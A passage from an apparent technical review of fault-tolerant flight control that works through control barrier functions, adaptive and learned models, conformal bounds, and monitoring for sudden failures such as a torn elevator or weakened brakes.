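For the vehicle, h = D − v²/16. With α(h) = h, the condition becomes u ≥ 8·(1 − h/v), where u is the braking deceleration. At 20 m/s and 40 metres, h is 15 and the vehicle must brake at 2 m/s² or more. At the same speed and 25 metres, h is 0 and the vehicle must brake at its maximum of 8 m/s².

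The filter applies the permitted input closest to the command. At 40 metres, if the driver tries to hold a constant speed, the filter brakes at 2 m/s². If the driver is already braking at 3 m/s², the filter changes nothing. With several inputs, the filter finds the closest permitted combination by solving a quadratic program, which minimises a squared difference subject to linear constraints.

The filter depends on its model most when the state is near the limit. In the example aircraft, the pitch rate q must stay below 20 degrees per second. With h = 20 − q and α(h) = 2h, the filter requires δ ≤ (40 − 3q)/20, so a pilot who keeps pulling up approaches 20 degrees per second without exceeding it. If the elevator has lost only 10% of its effectiveness, the same filter lets the pitch rate settle at 21.2 degrees per second, and the wing breaks. With the torn elevator, the pitch rate is still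 rising at 15 degrees per second squared when it reaches the limit.

*Closed-Loop Model-Based Control Barrier Functions with Application to Robust Flight Envelope Protection* (2026) gives an example of a related weakness, in which a filter kept the pitch rate within limits but the control loop had no gain or phase margin while the filter was active. The filter changed the input without accounting for the resulting closed-loop behaviour.

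### A failure that shrinks the safe set

Suppose the vehicle is travelling at 20 m/s, 40 metres from the obstacle, when its maximum braking falls from 8 to 4 m/s². It now needs 50 metres to stop instead of 25. Even if it brakes fully from that instant, it hits the obstacle at √(20² − 2·4·40) = 8.9 m/s. The controller cannot prevent the collision by learning about the brakes, because the failure has shrunk the safe set and the vehicle is now outside it.

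The filter's quadratic program has no solution here either, because stopping within 40 metres requires braking at 5 m/s² and the brakes provide only 4. In *Feasibility and Explicit Safety Filters for Control Barrier Functions in Linear Systems*, Mousavi, Cohen and colleagues (2026) study this conflict between safety and actuator limits. For linear plants with linear limits, they derive explicit regions in which the program has a solution. A designer could repeat such a calculation for each foreseen failure.

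A controller therefore needs a safety margin before a failure occurs. To stay safe if its braking power halves, the vehicle must keep D ≥ v²/8 while the brakes are still healthy. It can't wait for evidence of the failure, because it gets no data about the weakened brakes until it uses them.

This margin slows every journey. If the driver can see 40 metres of road, healthy brakes allow 25.3 m/s. Allowing for the loss of half the braking force reduces this to 17.9 m/s, so the journey takes 41% longer. Allowing for a 75% loss halves the original speed, and no speed is safe against a complete loss. The designer has to decide which failures justify a lower speed.

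*Contingency Model Predictive Control for Automated Vehicles* (2019) tested this trade-off on an automated Volkswagen GTI. The controller plans a path for the expected conditions while keeping an escape plan available for an anticipated emergency, in this case ice with a friction coefficient of 0.10. On a snow-covered road, the car left the desired path slightly to keep the escape plan within the road, although it never met any ice. On a turn that led onto polished ice, an ordinary predictive controller lost control of the car, and no manoeuvre after reaching the ice could have saved it. With the contingency controller, the car drifted only 20 centimetres over the road edge. This is good evidence for keeping a safety margin in advance, but the designers had specified the ice hazard beforehand, and the car still crossed the road edge. Its measured motion also differed significantly from both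 plans.

### Adaptive barrier functions

If the failure leaves some margin, the controller can use it while it learns. Taylor and Ames introduced adaptive control barrier functions for plants with unknown constant parameters and known control effectiveness. Their simplest example is

dx/dt = θ + u, with |x| ≤ 1 and h = 1 − x²

The unknown parameter θ could be the constant push of a jammed control surface. As in a Lyapunov proof of tracking, the method combines the state and the parameter error θ̃ in one function, h − θ̃²/(2γ), where h is nonnegative when the state is within its limits and γ is the adaptation gain. The input and the adaptation law are designed so that this function never decreases. If it starts at zero or above, h can never become negative.

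The starting condition is

γ ≥ c²/(2·h(x₀))

where c is the largest possible initial error in θ. For c = 1, the gain must be at least 0.5 if x starts at 0, 2.6 at 0.9 and 25 at 0.99. A sudden failure restarts the proof from wherever the state happens to be. If actuator lag limits γ to 2.6, the proof covers the failure only if |x| is at most 0.9 when it happens. The designer can therefore calculate the margin in advance, given a bound on how far the failure can move θ.

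This first method is very conservative. It forbids any action that would lower h according to the estimated model, so the controller cannot steer toward the limit even from far away. Relaxing this requirement to the usual condition, dh/dt ≥ −α(h), can break the guarantee. In the example, Taylor and Ames prove that one such controller makes x oscillate and repeatedly leave the permitted range.

In a cruise-control simulation, keeping h constant until the car got close to its minimum distance avoided some of the conservatism. The controller started with friction estimates ten times too high. The program also let the controller exceed the limits on acceleration and braking, at a penalty, so that a solution always existed. This is reasonable for limits that protect passengers' comfort, but a failed brake cannot supply the extra force.

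*Robust Adaptive Control Barrier Functions* (2020) lets the state approach the limit but tightens that limit by a buffer based on the worst parameter error. In the example, the buffer in h is c²/(2γ), or 0.19 for c = 1 and γ = 2.6, which again keeps |x| below 0.9. To shrink the buffer, the paper adds set membership identification, which keeps a set of possible parameter values instead of a single estimate and discards values inconsistent with new measurements (*Uncertainty Quantification for Recursive Estimation in Adaptive Safety-Critical Control*, 2023). Halving c cuts the buffer to a quarter and lets x reach 0.976. The 2020 paper demonstrates the method on an aircraft's pitch motion with uncertain aerodynamics.

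But this learning can make a later failure more dangerous. Fisher, Autenrieb and Annaswamy (2025) point out in *An Error-Based Safety Buffer for Safe Adaptive Control (Extended Version)* that set membership identification works only for parameters that never change. After a long healthy flight, the set may contain only healthy values, so the failed plant's parameters lie outside it. If a detector restores the original set, the larger buffer returns at once, perhaps when x is already at 0.97.

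A torn elevator needs a method that treats control effectiveness as uncertain. In *Robust Control Barrier Functions for Nonlinear Control Systems with Uncertainty*, Cohen, Belta and Tron (2022) allow unknown parameters in both the plant's own motion and the effect of its inputs, and use data to narrow their range. Suppose G is known only to lie between 5 and 20. At the limit of 20 degrees per second, the filter must apply −4 degrees of elevator, although −1 would be enough for the healthy aircraft. The larger deflection is enough for the torn elevator from the moment it tears. If the range includes zero, however, no deflection satisfies the condition for every G.

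*Unmatched Control Barrier Functions* (Lopez and Slotine, 2022) handles unmatched uncertainty, which the input cannot cancel directly. The method builds a family of barrier functions, one for each possible model, and uses the current estimate to select among them. It adjusts the adaptation gain to keep the safe set invariant. The method still requires one of those models to describe the failed aircraft.

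*Composite Adaptive Control Barrier Functions for Safety-Critical Systems with Parametric Uncertainty* (2026) combines the tracking error, the parameter error and a barrier term that grows without limit near the edge of the safe set in one energy function. It proves that a system that starts in the safe set stays there if its parameters are bounded, without requiring persistent excitation. It also shows that the method permits every input that a worst-case filter would. The method requires the unknown parameters to multiply known functions, so the model may not cover a new kind of force after damage. The paper tests the method in simulations of cruise control, a wheeled robot and a drone flying through a narrow gate.

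### A buffer that shrinks with the error

Fisher and colleagues aim to remove the lasting conservatism. Their controller makes the plant follow a reference model, as in the adaptive designs described earlier, and keeps that model away from the limit by a buffer larger than the current gap between the model and the plant. The buffer disappears as adaptation closes the gap.

In the one-state aircraft, suppose G is known but damage changes a, the rate at which the pitch rate grows by itself. The reference model is dq_m/dt = −2q_m + r, the limit is 20 degrees per second, and the estimate of a can be wrong by at most 1. With α(h) = 2h, and leaving out a small constant margin, the method gives

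r ≤ 40 − Δ, with Δ = |q·(q − q_m)|/(20 − q_m)

If the aircraft follows the model exactly, Δ is zero and the pilot can command the full 20 degrees per second. If the model is at 18 degrees per second and the aircraft at 19, Δ is 9.5. The command r can then be at most 30.5, which makes the model slow down by 5.5 degrees per second every second. The buffer grows as the gap between the model and the aircraft widens and as the limit gets closer.

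For known control effectiveness, the theorem guarantees that the plant never leaves the safe set and that both the gap and the buffer tend to zero. It needs no persistent excitation. The main assumptions are:

- The controller measures the whole state, and the plant is linear apart from matched uncertainty.
- The unknown parameters are constant and lie in a known bounded range.
- The reference model starts further from the limit than the initial gap.
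- The safe set is bounded, and the constraint holds without help wherever the input has almost no effect on it.

A sudden failure breaks the assumption of constant parameters, but the safety result still seems to hold if the parameters stay within the stated range and the designer allows for the larger tracking error that may follow. The inequality that keeps the plant within its limits uses only that range and the current gap, which does not jump when the parameters do.

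A second theorem covers unknown control effectiveness, provided that each input's effectiveness lies between known positive bounds. Far from the limit, the controller operates as if adaptation has succeeded. Close to the limit, it operates as if the parameters were the worst in the range, and in between it blends the two. The plant again stays in the safe set. The theorem applies to the torn elevator if the lower bound on G is 5 or less, but not to a complete loss of effectiveness or a reversed control, because the effectiveness is then zero or negative.

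Neither theorem includes actuator limits, which Fisher and colleagues leave to future work. If the vehicle's brakes lose half their effectiveness, the remaining effectiveness is still well within a positive range, and a command of 10 m/s² would produce the 5 m/s² needed to stop in 40 metres. The theorem would therefore cover this stop, but the vehicle cannot make it because its brakes accept commands only up to 8 m/s².

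They tested both methods on a simulated mass attached to a spring and damper, with a desired path that led through a circular pillar and ended inside it. The spring stiffness, for example, was known only to be between 0 and 3 newtons per metre, and the controllers started with an estimate of 2 when the true value was 1. The earlier adaptive and robust adaptive methods stayed well away from the pillar. The new ones passed much closer, and their distance from it shrank as the tracking error fell. The blended method came closest, but its command began to jitter after about 12 seconds because the computer updated it only 100 times a second. The jitter was worse when the mass was unknown, and set membership identification reduced it.

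Nothing failed during these runs, though the initial errors resemble a failure at time zero with the mass already at a safe distance. Where the mass was unknown, the controller began with an estimate of 2 kilograms instead of the true 1.1, so the applied forces were nearly twice as effective as it assumed, whereas a failed actuator would be less effective than assumed. The simulated plant also doesn't meet the condition that the safe set be bounded, although Fisher and colleagues describe a way to relax that condition.

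### Probabilistic bounds after a shift

When no worst-case bound is available, a designer can try to estimate one from recent prediction errors. Conformal prediction does this without assuming a particular error distribution. For example, a designer can sort 99 past errors that were not used to train the model from smallest to largest and use the 90th as the bound. The next error has at least a 90% chance of being within that bound.

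This works if the data are exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of them is equally likely. A failure violates this condition. If all 99 errors come from the healthy aircraft, they give no information about the size of the next error after the failure.

Barber, Candès and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Prediction Beyond Exchangeability*, give recent errors more weight. An error that is m samples old gets weight ρ^m, with ρ just below 1, much like the forgetting factor in RLS. For a target of 1 − α (here α is the permitted chance of a miss), the coverage is at least

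1 − α − Σ w̃ᵢ·dᵢ

where w̃ᵢ is the normalised weight of sample i. The distance dᵢ, between 0 and 1, measures how much the distribution of the data changes if sample i trades places with the new one. For independent samples, a sudden change k samples ago costs at most ρᵏ. With a 90% target, ρ = 0.99 and 100 samples a second, this gives:

| Time since the failure | Largest loss of coverage | Guaranteed coverage |
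|---|---|---|
| 0.1 seconds | 90% | none |
| 1 second | 37% | 53% |
| 2.3 seconds | 10% | 80% |
| 4.6 seconds | 1% | 89% |

The example aircraft's wing breaks after 2.8 seconds, so the guarantee is weakest when it is most needed. Forgetting faster helps only up to a point, because the method gives some weight to the error it has not yet seen, which it treats as infinite. At ρ = 0.9 this weight exceeds 10%, so the 90% interval becomes infinitely wide and the filter has no usable bound.

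Weighting works better for gradual drift. On Australian electricity data, the coverage of ordinary conformal prediction fell far below its 90% target for a long period, while the weighted version stayed close to it. As *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) states, the theorem requires fixed weights, so it does not directly cover a controller that discards old errors when it detects a failure. Barber and colleagues add that no method can guarantee coverage for an entirely new distribution without further assumptions.

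### Neural Barriers under this test

*Neural Barriers* combines weighted conformal prediction with a safety filter. A neural network learns the difference between a nominal model and the measured motion, and conformal prediction estimates an interval for the network's error. The filter then chooses an input that is safe for every error within that interval. The computer updates the filter 100 times a second, the interval 10 times and the network twice.

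The paper states that the interval covers the true difference with probability 1 − α, citing Barber and colleagues, but omits the loss term they subtract from that probability. After a sudden change, that term can be as large as 1 − α. In the paper's simulations, coverage was below the 60% target for about the first 10 seconds, then approached it. Averaged over whole runs, the online version's coverage was between 57% and 67%.

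Coverage at each moment is also a weaker guarantee than safety throughout a flight. A filter that uses a correct interval 60% of the time can still let the system leave the safe set during the other 40%. The online controller never hit an obstacle in the simulations, but the coverage theorem does not explain why it was safer than the target would suggest.

A stricter version of the interval assumes that the unknown dynamics and the trajectory change smoothly, so it does not cover a sudden failure. Its formula is also valid only if time is counted in sampling steps. For example, a constant model error of 1 m/s² changes the velocity by 0.01 m/s in a hundredth of a second. If time is measured in seconds, the formula gives an error bound of 0.02 m/s² for this case, which is fifty times too small.

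The model cannot represent a loss of control effectiveness, because the network's correction depends only on the state and the filter treats the effect of the input as known. Suppose the elevator tears while the controller applies δ = −0.15·q. The missing pitch acceleration, −15·δ, then equals 2.25·q, which the network can fit perfectly. At 20 degrees per second, the filter would calculate that −3.25 degrees of elevator is enough, but the torn elevator needs −4, so the pitch rate would keep rising.

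The physical test used wind, which fits the model better. A 38-gram drone flew a figure of eight past two obstacles in a 7.6 m/s wind from fans, with a coverage target of 90%. Over five trials per version, the drone came too close to an obstacle 0.38% to 1.43% of the time with the learning controllers, compared with 0.06% with a robust filter that did not learn. The learning controllers were more efficient, keeping the drone an average of 12 to 18 centimetres beyond the minimum distance instead of the filter's 27. With two robust adaptive baselines, the drone was too close 53% of the time.

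*Neural Barriers* claims that none of three earlier learning-based methods, one of them from largely the same team, has a provable guarantee when the model is wrong. The claim would be false for online methods in general, since Taylor and Ames, for example, prove forward invariance under stated assumptions.

A fairer objection in the paper is that the robust adaptive methods assume the unknown force is a constant combination of known functions. In the paper's single-obstacle simulations, a well-tuned method of this kind with the right functions stayed safe when the force kept a constant form, but was outside the limit for 42.5% of the time when the force alternated between attraction and repulsion. This result doesn't refute the theorem, because the alternating force violates its assumptions. A torn elevator would violate the assumptions of *Neural Barriers* in the same way.

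### Predictive control with a growing margin

Model predictive control plans a sequence of inputs that keeps the predicted states within limits, applies the first input and then plans again. *Cognitive-Flexible Control via Latent Model Reorganization with Predictive Safety Guarantees* (Nuchkrua and Boonto, 2026) adds a learned model and a safety margin that grows with surprise. Surprise is the negative logarithm of the probability density that the model assigned to the latest measurement, so it is large when the model predicted badly.

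In the main simulation, the plant's dynamics changed abruptly at step 300. Surprise rose sharply and tracking worsened, then the controller recovered as its model adapted. All states and inputs stayed within limits. A predictive controller with a fixed model had a lasting tracking error, and a robust one with a fixed margin stayed within limits but tracked more cautiously.

The switch was a mild test of safety. The input was as effective as before, and the plant was stable before and after. Apart from a small nonlinear term, deviations shrank by about 3% per step before the switch and 7% after it, so the new plant was better damped. The first state followed a sine wave of amplitude 1 within limits of ±3. A controller that set the input to zero at the switch would also have stayed within the limits.

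The guarantee assumes a bound on the one-step prediction error, including at the step when the dynamics change. The controller cannot get that bound from surprise in time, because it calculates surprise only after seeing the result. The margin in the proof is also only one standard deviation of the model's prediction. Even with a correct Gaussian model and a single state, the error would exceed this margin in the dangerous direction 16% of the time.

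The proof that a safe plan will always exist reuses the previous plan, shifted by one step. This works if the margin stays the same or shrinks. After a failure, larger-than-expected prediction errors widen the margin, and the old plan may not satisfy the new constraints. If the state is already close to a limit, there may be no plan that satisfies them.

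## What a local model cannot remember or foresee

The filters and planners described so far need a designer to specify limits in advance, because a local model cannot find them. A local model describes only how the aircraft responds near its present state, so it gives no information about limits farther away. It also gradually loses what it learned about states the aircraft has left. Both shortcomings remain even when the model fits every measurement perfectly.

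### Relearning on every return

Suppose an aircraft alternates between 50 metres per second, where its control effectiveness G is about 10, and 70 metres per second, where G is 20. It speeds up in smooth air with the elevator almost still, so RLS gets no useful data and the estimate is still 10 when the aircraft reaches 70 metres per second. The true value is then twice the estimate, which is the edge of the idealised stable range for INDI. Once the elevator moves enough, an estimator with a forgetting factor of 0.99 and 100 samples a second takes 2.3 seconds to come within 5% of 20, however many times the aircraft has returned to this speed before.

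A table indexed by airspeed would avoid this delay. Raising the forgetting factor to 1 would not, because equal amounts of data from both speeds would give a single estimate of about 15, which is wrong at both.

Even a failure rarely makes every stored value wrong. A jammed rudder leaves the elevator's response at each airspeed mostly unchanged, so an estimator that discards all its stored values has to relearn that response along with whatever the failure changed.

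### A stall that the data do not reveal

A wing's lift grows with its angle of attack until the wing stalls, meaning that the airflow separates from the upper surface and lift falls. For example, a wing's lift coefficient (a measure of lift that allows for airspeed and wing size) might rise by 0.1 per degree up to 14 degrees, stay at 1.4 up to 15 degrees, and then fall by 0.1 per degree. A linear model fitted at 12 degrees would be exact up to 14 degrees but would predict a coefficient of 1.8 at 18 degrees, where the true value is 1.1, lower than the 1.2 at 12 degrees.

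Now let an agent plan with a quadratic cost-to-go, as the iADP controller on the Citation did. The pilot needs a coefficient of 1.6, perhaps to pull out of a dive, and the cost is the square of the shortfall or excess:

| Angle of attack | Predicted lift | True lift | Predicted cost | True cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12° | 1.2 | 1.2 | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| 14° | 1.4 | 1.4 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| 15° | 1.5 | 1.4 | 0.01 | 0.04 |
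| 16° | 1.6 | 1.3 | 0 | 0.09 |
| 18° | 1.8 | 1.1 | 0.04 | 0.25 |

The predicted cost is a parabola with its lowest point at 16 degrees, so every step towards 16 looks like an improvement. The true cost is lowest between 14 and 15 degrees and has more than doubled by 16. More data from below 14 degrees would only make the agent more certain of the parabola.

Knowing the exact slope at every step does not solve the problem. At 12 degrees the lift is 0.4 short, so the controller adds 4 degrees and reaches 16, where the lift is 1.3 and the slope is −0.1. Using this slope, it calculates that subtracting 3 degrees will add the missing 0.3, so it moves to 13. The lift there is also 1.3, but the slope is positive again, so the controller returns to 16. It keeps stalling and recovering, and never settles at 14 degrees, where the lift is 1.4.

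If the estimated slope stays at +0.1, the controller goes from 16 degrees to 19 and then 25, and the shortfall doubles each time. This is the reversed-sign case of INDI, although nothing on the aircraft has broken.

### The case for staying local

A global model of the healthy aircraft would include the stall, but damage can make that model wrong, so supporters of local models prefer not to depend on one. *Global Incremental Flight Control for Agile Maneuvering of a Tailsitter Flying Wing* (2022) uses its model only as a local approximation and, like INDI, uses measured acceleration to account for what the model leaves out.

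A local model also has few parameters, and an engineer can read each one as a physical slope and check its sign. The controller in *Accurate Tracking of Aggressive Quadrotor Trajectories using Incremental Nonlinear Dynamic Inversion* (2018) needs only a few vehicle-specific parameters, and in simulation the quadrotor quickly reached the commanded acceleration even when these were badly wrong. Estimating few parameters also takes little data. Teirlinck and van Kampen (2024), in *Hybrid Soft Actor-Critic and Incremental Dual Heuristic Programming Reinforcement Learning*, call this the main advantage of incremental learning methods, one that could let the methods react to severe failures.

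The most ambitious claim is that a local model is valid everywhere, as long as control is fast enough to keep the state near its path. *Nonlinear Incremental Control for Flexible Aircraft Trajectory Tracking and Load Alleviation* (2021) requires that its flight-path controller have a high enough sampling frequency and that the ratio of true to estimated effectiveness stay within INDI's usual range. The only model parameters in this effectiveness are the wing area and the slope of the lift curve. Past 15 degrees, the example wing's slope changes sign and the ratio becomes −1, which no sampling frequency can correct.

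The estimated slope takes time to reflect a change in the true slope, which limits how much fast control can help. If the estimate were always up to date, the controller could take small steps, turn back as soon as lift began to fall, and stay near the top of the curve. Suppose the wing pitches up at a steady 10 degrees per second, with 100 samples a second and a forgetting factor of 0.99. The flat part of the curve lasts a tenth of a second and lowers the estimated slope only from 0.1 to 0.09. The estimate takes another 65 samples to change sign. By then the wing is at about 21.5 degrees and its lift coefficient has dropped to 0.75, the same as at 7.5 degrees. Throughout, the error in predicting lift one sample ahead never exceeds 0.02.

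With a forgetting factor of 0.9, the sign changes three samples after the wing passes 15 degrees, but the estimate is much noisier. Turning back may not be enough either, because the airflow over a stalled wing often reattaches only at a much lower angle. The claim therefore holds for following a path that the aircraft can fly, but a local model cannot determine which paths those are.

A designer can set a 14-degree limit for the healthy wing, but a failure can change the true limit. Ice, for example, can reduce a wing's maximum lift by 30%. If the lift slope stayed the same, the example wing would then reach its maximum just below 10 degrees, and a controller that kept it within the 14-degree limit could still stall it.

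### Policies trained before the failure

A simulated aircraft can stall thousands of times without harm, so a policy trained offline could in principle learn to avoid stalls before it flies. In *Soft Actor-Critic Deep Reinforcement Learning for Fault-Tolerant Flight Control*, Dally and van Kampen (2022) trained a policy offline for a simulated Cessna Citation. Soft actor-critic (SAC) rewards randomness in the policy as well as good performance, which encourages exploration during training. One network converted altitude errors into pitch commands, and another moved the elevator, ailerons and rudder. Each trained for about a million time steps, only on the healthy aircraft.

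Dally and van Kampen then froze both networks and introduced six failures: a rudder jammed at 15 degrees, a 70% loss of aileron effectiveness, an elevator limited to 2.5 degrees either way, a partly missing tail, icing, and a 300-kilogram load that slid to the back of the cabin. The aircraft stayed stable in all six, but the jammed rudder left errors of about 15 degrees in roll and 5 in pitch, and the aircraft had difficulty descending after the load moved.

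The paper credits the exploration and the networks' ability to generalise. It probably also helped that the policy commands changes in deflection, so it can keep adding elevator for as long as an error lasts. Training was unreliable, with only 7 of 27 runs meeting the tracking standard. By the paper's count, retraining on each failure brought no improvement in five of the six cases, although its own descriptions suggest that retraining reduced errors with both the jammed rudder and the shifted load.

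In the icing test, the policy never raised the elevator beyond about 4 degrees, which Dally and van Kampen interpret as avoiding the stall. However, the network that moves the elevator receives neither the angle of attack nor the airspeed, so it has no direct measure of how close the aircraft is to stalling. At best it has learned a limit on deflection that suits the healthy wing.

*MAVEN* (Zhou, Cao and colleagues, 2026) instead trains one policy on many faults and lets it infer which one is present. An encoder network compresses recent measurements, actions and rewards into six numbers, which the policy receives as extra inputs. Training used a simulated quadrotor in which any one rotor could lose 10% to 50% of its thrust. In flight, the weights of both networks stay fixed and only the six numbers change.

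At a 60% loss, which is outside the training range, this policy completed more than 70% of 100 random tracks. A policy trained on the same faults without the encoder completed 31%, although it completed over 96% at losses of up to 45%. A real drone with a smaller propeller on one rotor, which reduced that rotor's thrust by about 70% at hover, completed both test tracks.

This is good evidence that the policy can extrapolate to a larger fault of a familiar kind. However, the team fitted the propeller before take-off, so the test did not include a sudden loss in flight. After such a loss, the encoder would receive samples from both before and after it, and it ignores their order. If it kept 256 samples, as in training, replacing all those from before the loss would take 2.56 seconds at 100 samples a second.

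*Learning Families of Fixed-Wing Aircraft Control Policies with Hypernetwork-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proposes a test that also changes the kind of fault. The policies train on control surfaces stuck at fixed deflections, but in the test one surface jumps between deflections for up to ten seconds.

### An offline policy with an online critic

The hybrid controller of Teirlinck and van Kampen keeps an offline SAC policy as its memory. It freezes that policy's layers and places small trainable layers between them. The new layers start as identity matrices, so the controller's output at first matches the SAC policy's exactly. A critic and an incremental model, both learning in flight, then adjust the trainable layers. The controller first trains for 60 seconds on the healthy simulated Citation.

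When the elevator lost 70% of its effectiveness 30 seconds into a test flight, the average tracking error was 2.53% with the hybrid and 7.99% with the frozen policy alone. After a 90% loss of aileron effectiveness, the errors were 2.46% and 3.28%, about the same gap as with no failure (2.03% and 2.77%). The hybrid's pitch oscillated more in each case. Only 36 of 50 practice runs succeeded at the standard settings, but all 50 did when the critic started with smaller random weights.

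The incremental model had a forgetting factor of 1, so data from before the failure kept their full weight. The model probably still overestimated the elevator's effect when tracking was already good. An estimate with the correct sign may have been enough to push the policy in the right direction.

The trainable layers could also increase control inputs that the frozen policy usefully keeps small. When Dally and van Kampen retrained their policy on the iced aircraft, it raised the elevator further than the original had and had a larger altitude error. An online critic with a local model could cause the same problem, and the reported tests of the hybrid did not include icing. Teirlinck and van Kampen suggest the controller could return to the frozen policy if online learning went wrong, but they did not test this.

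Later hybrids change the offline part. In *Safe & Intelligent Control*, Vieira dos Santos and van Kampen (2025) use a version of SAC that learns the distribution of future rewards instead of only their average. They report better robustness to sensor noise and changing flight conditions. *Uncertainty-Aware Hybrid Reinforcement Learning for Fault-Tolerant Flight Control* adds an offline policy that takes uncertainty into account.

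### Learned features with an adaptive last layer

*OCCAM* (2024) provides evidence that a frozen encoder is not enough outside its training range. The method was trained without wind, then used to tune the controller of a small simulated quadrotor in winds of up to 0.5 metres per second. The average tracking error was under 7 centimetres when the method also adapted its model's weights online, and 30 centimetres when it relied on the encoder alone. L1 adaptive control, which needs no such training, had an average error of 10 centimetres. In tests within the training range, the encoder alone did about as well as the full method.

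*ARCADE* (Yadav, Das and colleagues, 2025) adapts only the last layer. A network trained offline and then frozen converts the state and input into a short list of features z, eight for a drone. The correction to a standard physics model is θz, and the controller updates the matrix θ by Bayesian linear regression. This is equivalent to RLS without forgetting, and it also gives an uncertainty for each prediction.

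To handle sudden changes, the algorithm considers at every sample both the hypothesis that the dynamics have continued as before and the hypothesis that they have just changed. Under the hypothesis of a change, it multiplies the stored information by β², with β slightly below 1, before adding the new sample. It keeps the most likely histories of changepoints (15 for the drone) and averages their predictions, weighted by likelihood.

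In a simulation of a cart balancing a pole, the researchers pushed the cart and reduced its masses by 10% during the run. The accumulated prediction error was 5.83 with the changepoint rule, 10.28 without it and 24.03 with no online learning. They then flew a 550-gram drone in figures of eight with a payload swinging from a cable, and released the payload in mid-flight. With a 175-gram payload at 2.5 metres per second, online learning without the changepoint rule provided most of the improvement, reducing the tracking error from 0.269 metres with the physics model alone to 0.135. Adding the rule reduced it to 0.120.

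For the drone, where β = 0.997, each changepoint that Yadav and colleagues describe as a reset removes only 0.6% of the stored information, and removing half would take about 115 in a row. The hypotheses that a changepoint did or did not occur therefore make almost identical predictions for any one sample, and it is hard to tell them apart from a single measurement. In the cart simulation, where β was 0.9, each changepoint removed 19%. The printed formula for a history's score counts each measurement twice, because it uses the probability of a changepoint after seeing the measurement when it should use the probability before seeing it.

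The flights went only partly beyond the training data. The training payloads were rigidly attached and weighed 10, 100 and 200 grams, so the swinging was new, but the training data already covered the weight. Dropping the payload brought the drone close to its lightest training condition and gave it more spare thrust, whereas a failed rotor would reduce its spare thrust.

A theorem bounds the method's error relative to that of the best sequence of last layers, chosen in hindsight with at most κ changes. Over T samples, the method's total squared error exceeds that of the best sequence by at most an amount proportional to (1 + κℓ)·log T, where ℓ is the number of features. But the method and the best sequence use the same frozen features. If these features cannot represent a failure, both will predict badly, and the guarantee will still hold. The proof also assumes that the true history of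 changes remains among the few histories the algorithm keeps.

The uncertainty estimate has the same limitation. Suppose the only feature for the example wing is its angle of attack. After 1,000 measurements at 12 degrees with a noise of 0.02, Bayesian regression predicts a lift coefficient of 1.8 at 18 degrees with a standard deviation of 0.001. The prediction is wrong by 0.7 because the calculation accounts for uncertainty about the slope of the line but not for the possibility that lift stops following a line.

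ARCADE's predictive controller also puts more weight on tracking errors as model uncertainty grows. At the drone's settings, a variance of 0.001 makes this weight about eight times larger. The cautious rule from dual control instead reduces the input, which seems safer for a damaged aircraft near its limits. Yadav and colleagues acknowledge that their fixed features may become unsuitable over time and leave the reliability of the uncertainty estimates in extreme conditions to future work.

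Other methods try to make the features less restrictive. *Unified Meta-Representation and Feedback Calibration for General Disturbance Estimation* (2026) argues that earlier methods need all disturbances to share a structure, and that combinations such as a gust and an unknown payload don't. It therefore trains on a wider range of simulated disturbances. *Self-Supervised Meta-Learning for All-Layer DNN-Based Adaptive Control with Stability Guarantees* (2024) adapts every layer of the network in flight, so the features can change, but the controller has to learn many more parameters from the same few seconds of data.

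### Self-repairing ensembles

*Self-Repairing Recurrent Ensembles for Real-Time Recovery from Distribution Shift* (Lemmel, Wendel Garcia and colleagues, 2026) addresses broken sensors with a controller made of several recurrent networks, which carry information from one time step to the next. During training, each network receives data from a different random subset of the sensors. If one sensor fails, the networks that never used it should still choose sensible actions.

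Each network outputs an action and a variance that expresses its confidence. The controller combines the actions one after another, giving more weight to those with lower variance. It then trains every network towards the combined action, adjusting the less confident ones more strongly. It updates the networks' weights after each time step, without an expert to supply correct actions.

In one test, a constant error of 0.1 in one joint-angle reading stopped a simulated four-legged robot from walking. Over 100 episodes of learning, ensembles whose networks each received readings from about 50% or 70% of the sensors recovered almost their original performance. An ensemble whose networks all received every reading did not recover, and neither did any ensemble with learning switched off. When a sensor failed completely and read zero, recovery was only partial. In a third test, a simulated running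 robot travelled further under steadily growing sensor noise when it kept learning.

These results show that the networks can correct one another when they depend on different sensors. But the walking robot started over in each of the 100 episodes, whereas an aircraft that loses control has one chance to recover. Lemmel and colleagues also did not test several sensor faults at once or use a physical robot.

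The method depends on affected networks giving a high variance, but a network outside its training range can give a wrong prediction with a low variance. The weights also depend on the order in which the networks are combined. If five networks have equal variances, the printed formula gives the last one half of the total weight and the first two a sixteenth each. Standard Kalman fusion would give each a fifth. If the last network depends on the faulty sensor, the training target may be poor.

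This method could not correct for a torn elevator. All the sensors would still be accurate, and all the networks would output deflections suited to the healthy aircraft. The training target includes no measure of whether the aircraft follows its command, so the networks would keep training one another to use too little elevator.

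## Detecting a failed model and handing over control

A learned model can be wrong even when its own uncertainty estimate is small, and all the models in an ensemble can output the same wrong elevator deflection. The system therefore needs a monitor outside the learner to detect when the model is no longer reliable enough to use, and a backup controller ready to take over.

### What a monitor can check

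The most direct evidence is the residual ε, the difference between the measured motion and the motion the model predicted one sample earlier. A monitor has to compare it with the error it should expect, which for RLS gives roughly

z = ε / (σ·√(1 + φᵀPφ))

where σ is the noise in one measurement. While the model fits, z stays between −2 and 2 about 95% of the time.

This test becomes useless after covariance wind-up. In the earlier example, ten quiet seconds raised P from 0.01 to about 230. A one-degree elevator movement then has an expected error of 15σ, so a residual of 10σ passes the test. The monitor therefore needs a separate limit on P. It also needs to check P's condition number, the ratio of its largest to its smallest eigenvalue. A high ratio means the data determine some combinations of coefficients far better than others, as happens while the elevator moves in proportion to pitch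 rate.

The sign of the estimated effectiveness, Ĝ, needs its own test. One rule is to act on Ĝ only if it exceeds three times its standard error. An estimate of 5 passes if its standard error is 1, but not if it is 2. If the errors are Gaussian and the standard error is correct, a control with no effect passes about once in 740 tests, and one with a reversed effect passes less often.

The limits for a range test are harder to set. INDI with a fast actuator needs Ĝ to be more than half the true value, so a monitor designed for a healthy aircraft with G = 20 should reject estimates below 10. But after the elevator tears, the correct estimate is 5, which this monitor would reject. The monitor should therefore raise an alarm when an estimate falls outside the healthy range, but it should not discard the estimate for that reason alone.

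Konatala and colleagues list the lack of effective monitoring tools as a known gap in verifying adaptive flight control. On their own flights, the watchdog displayed predictions and engineers made the decisions.

### A sequential test with numbers

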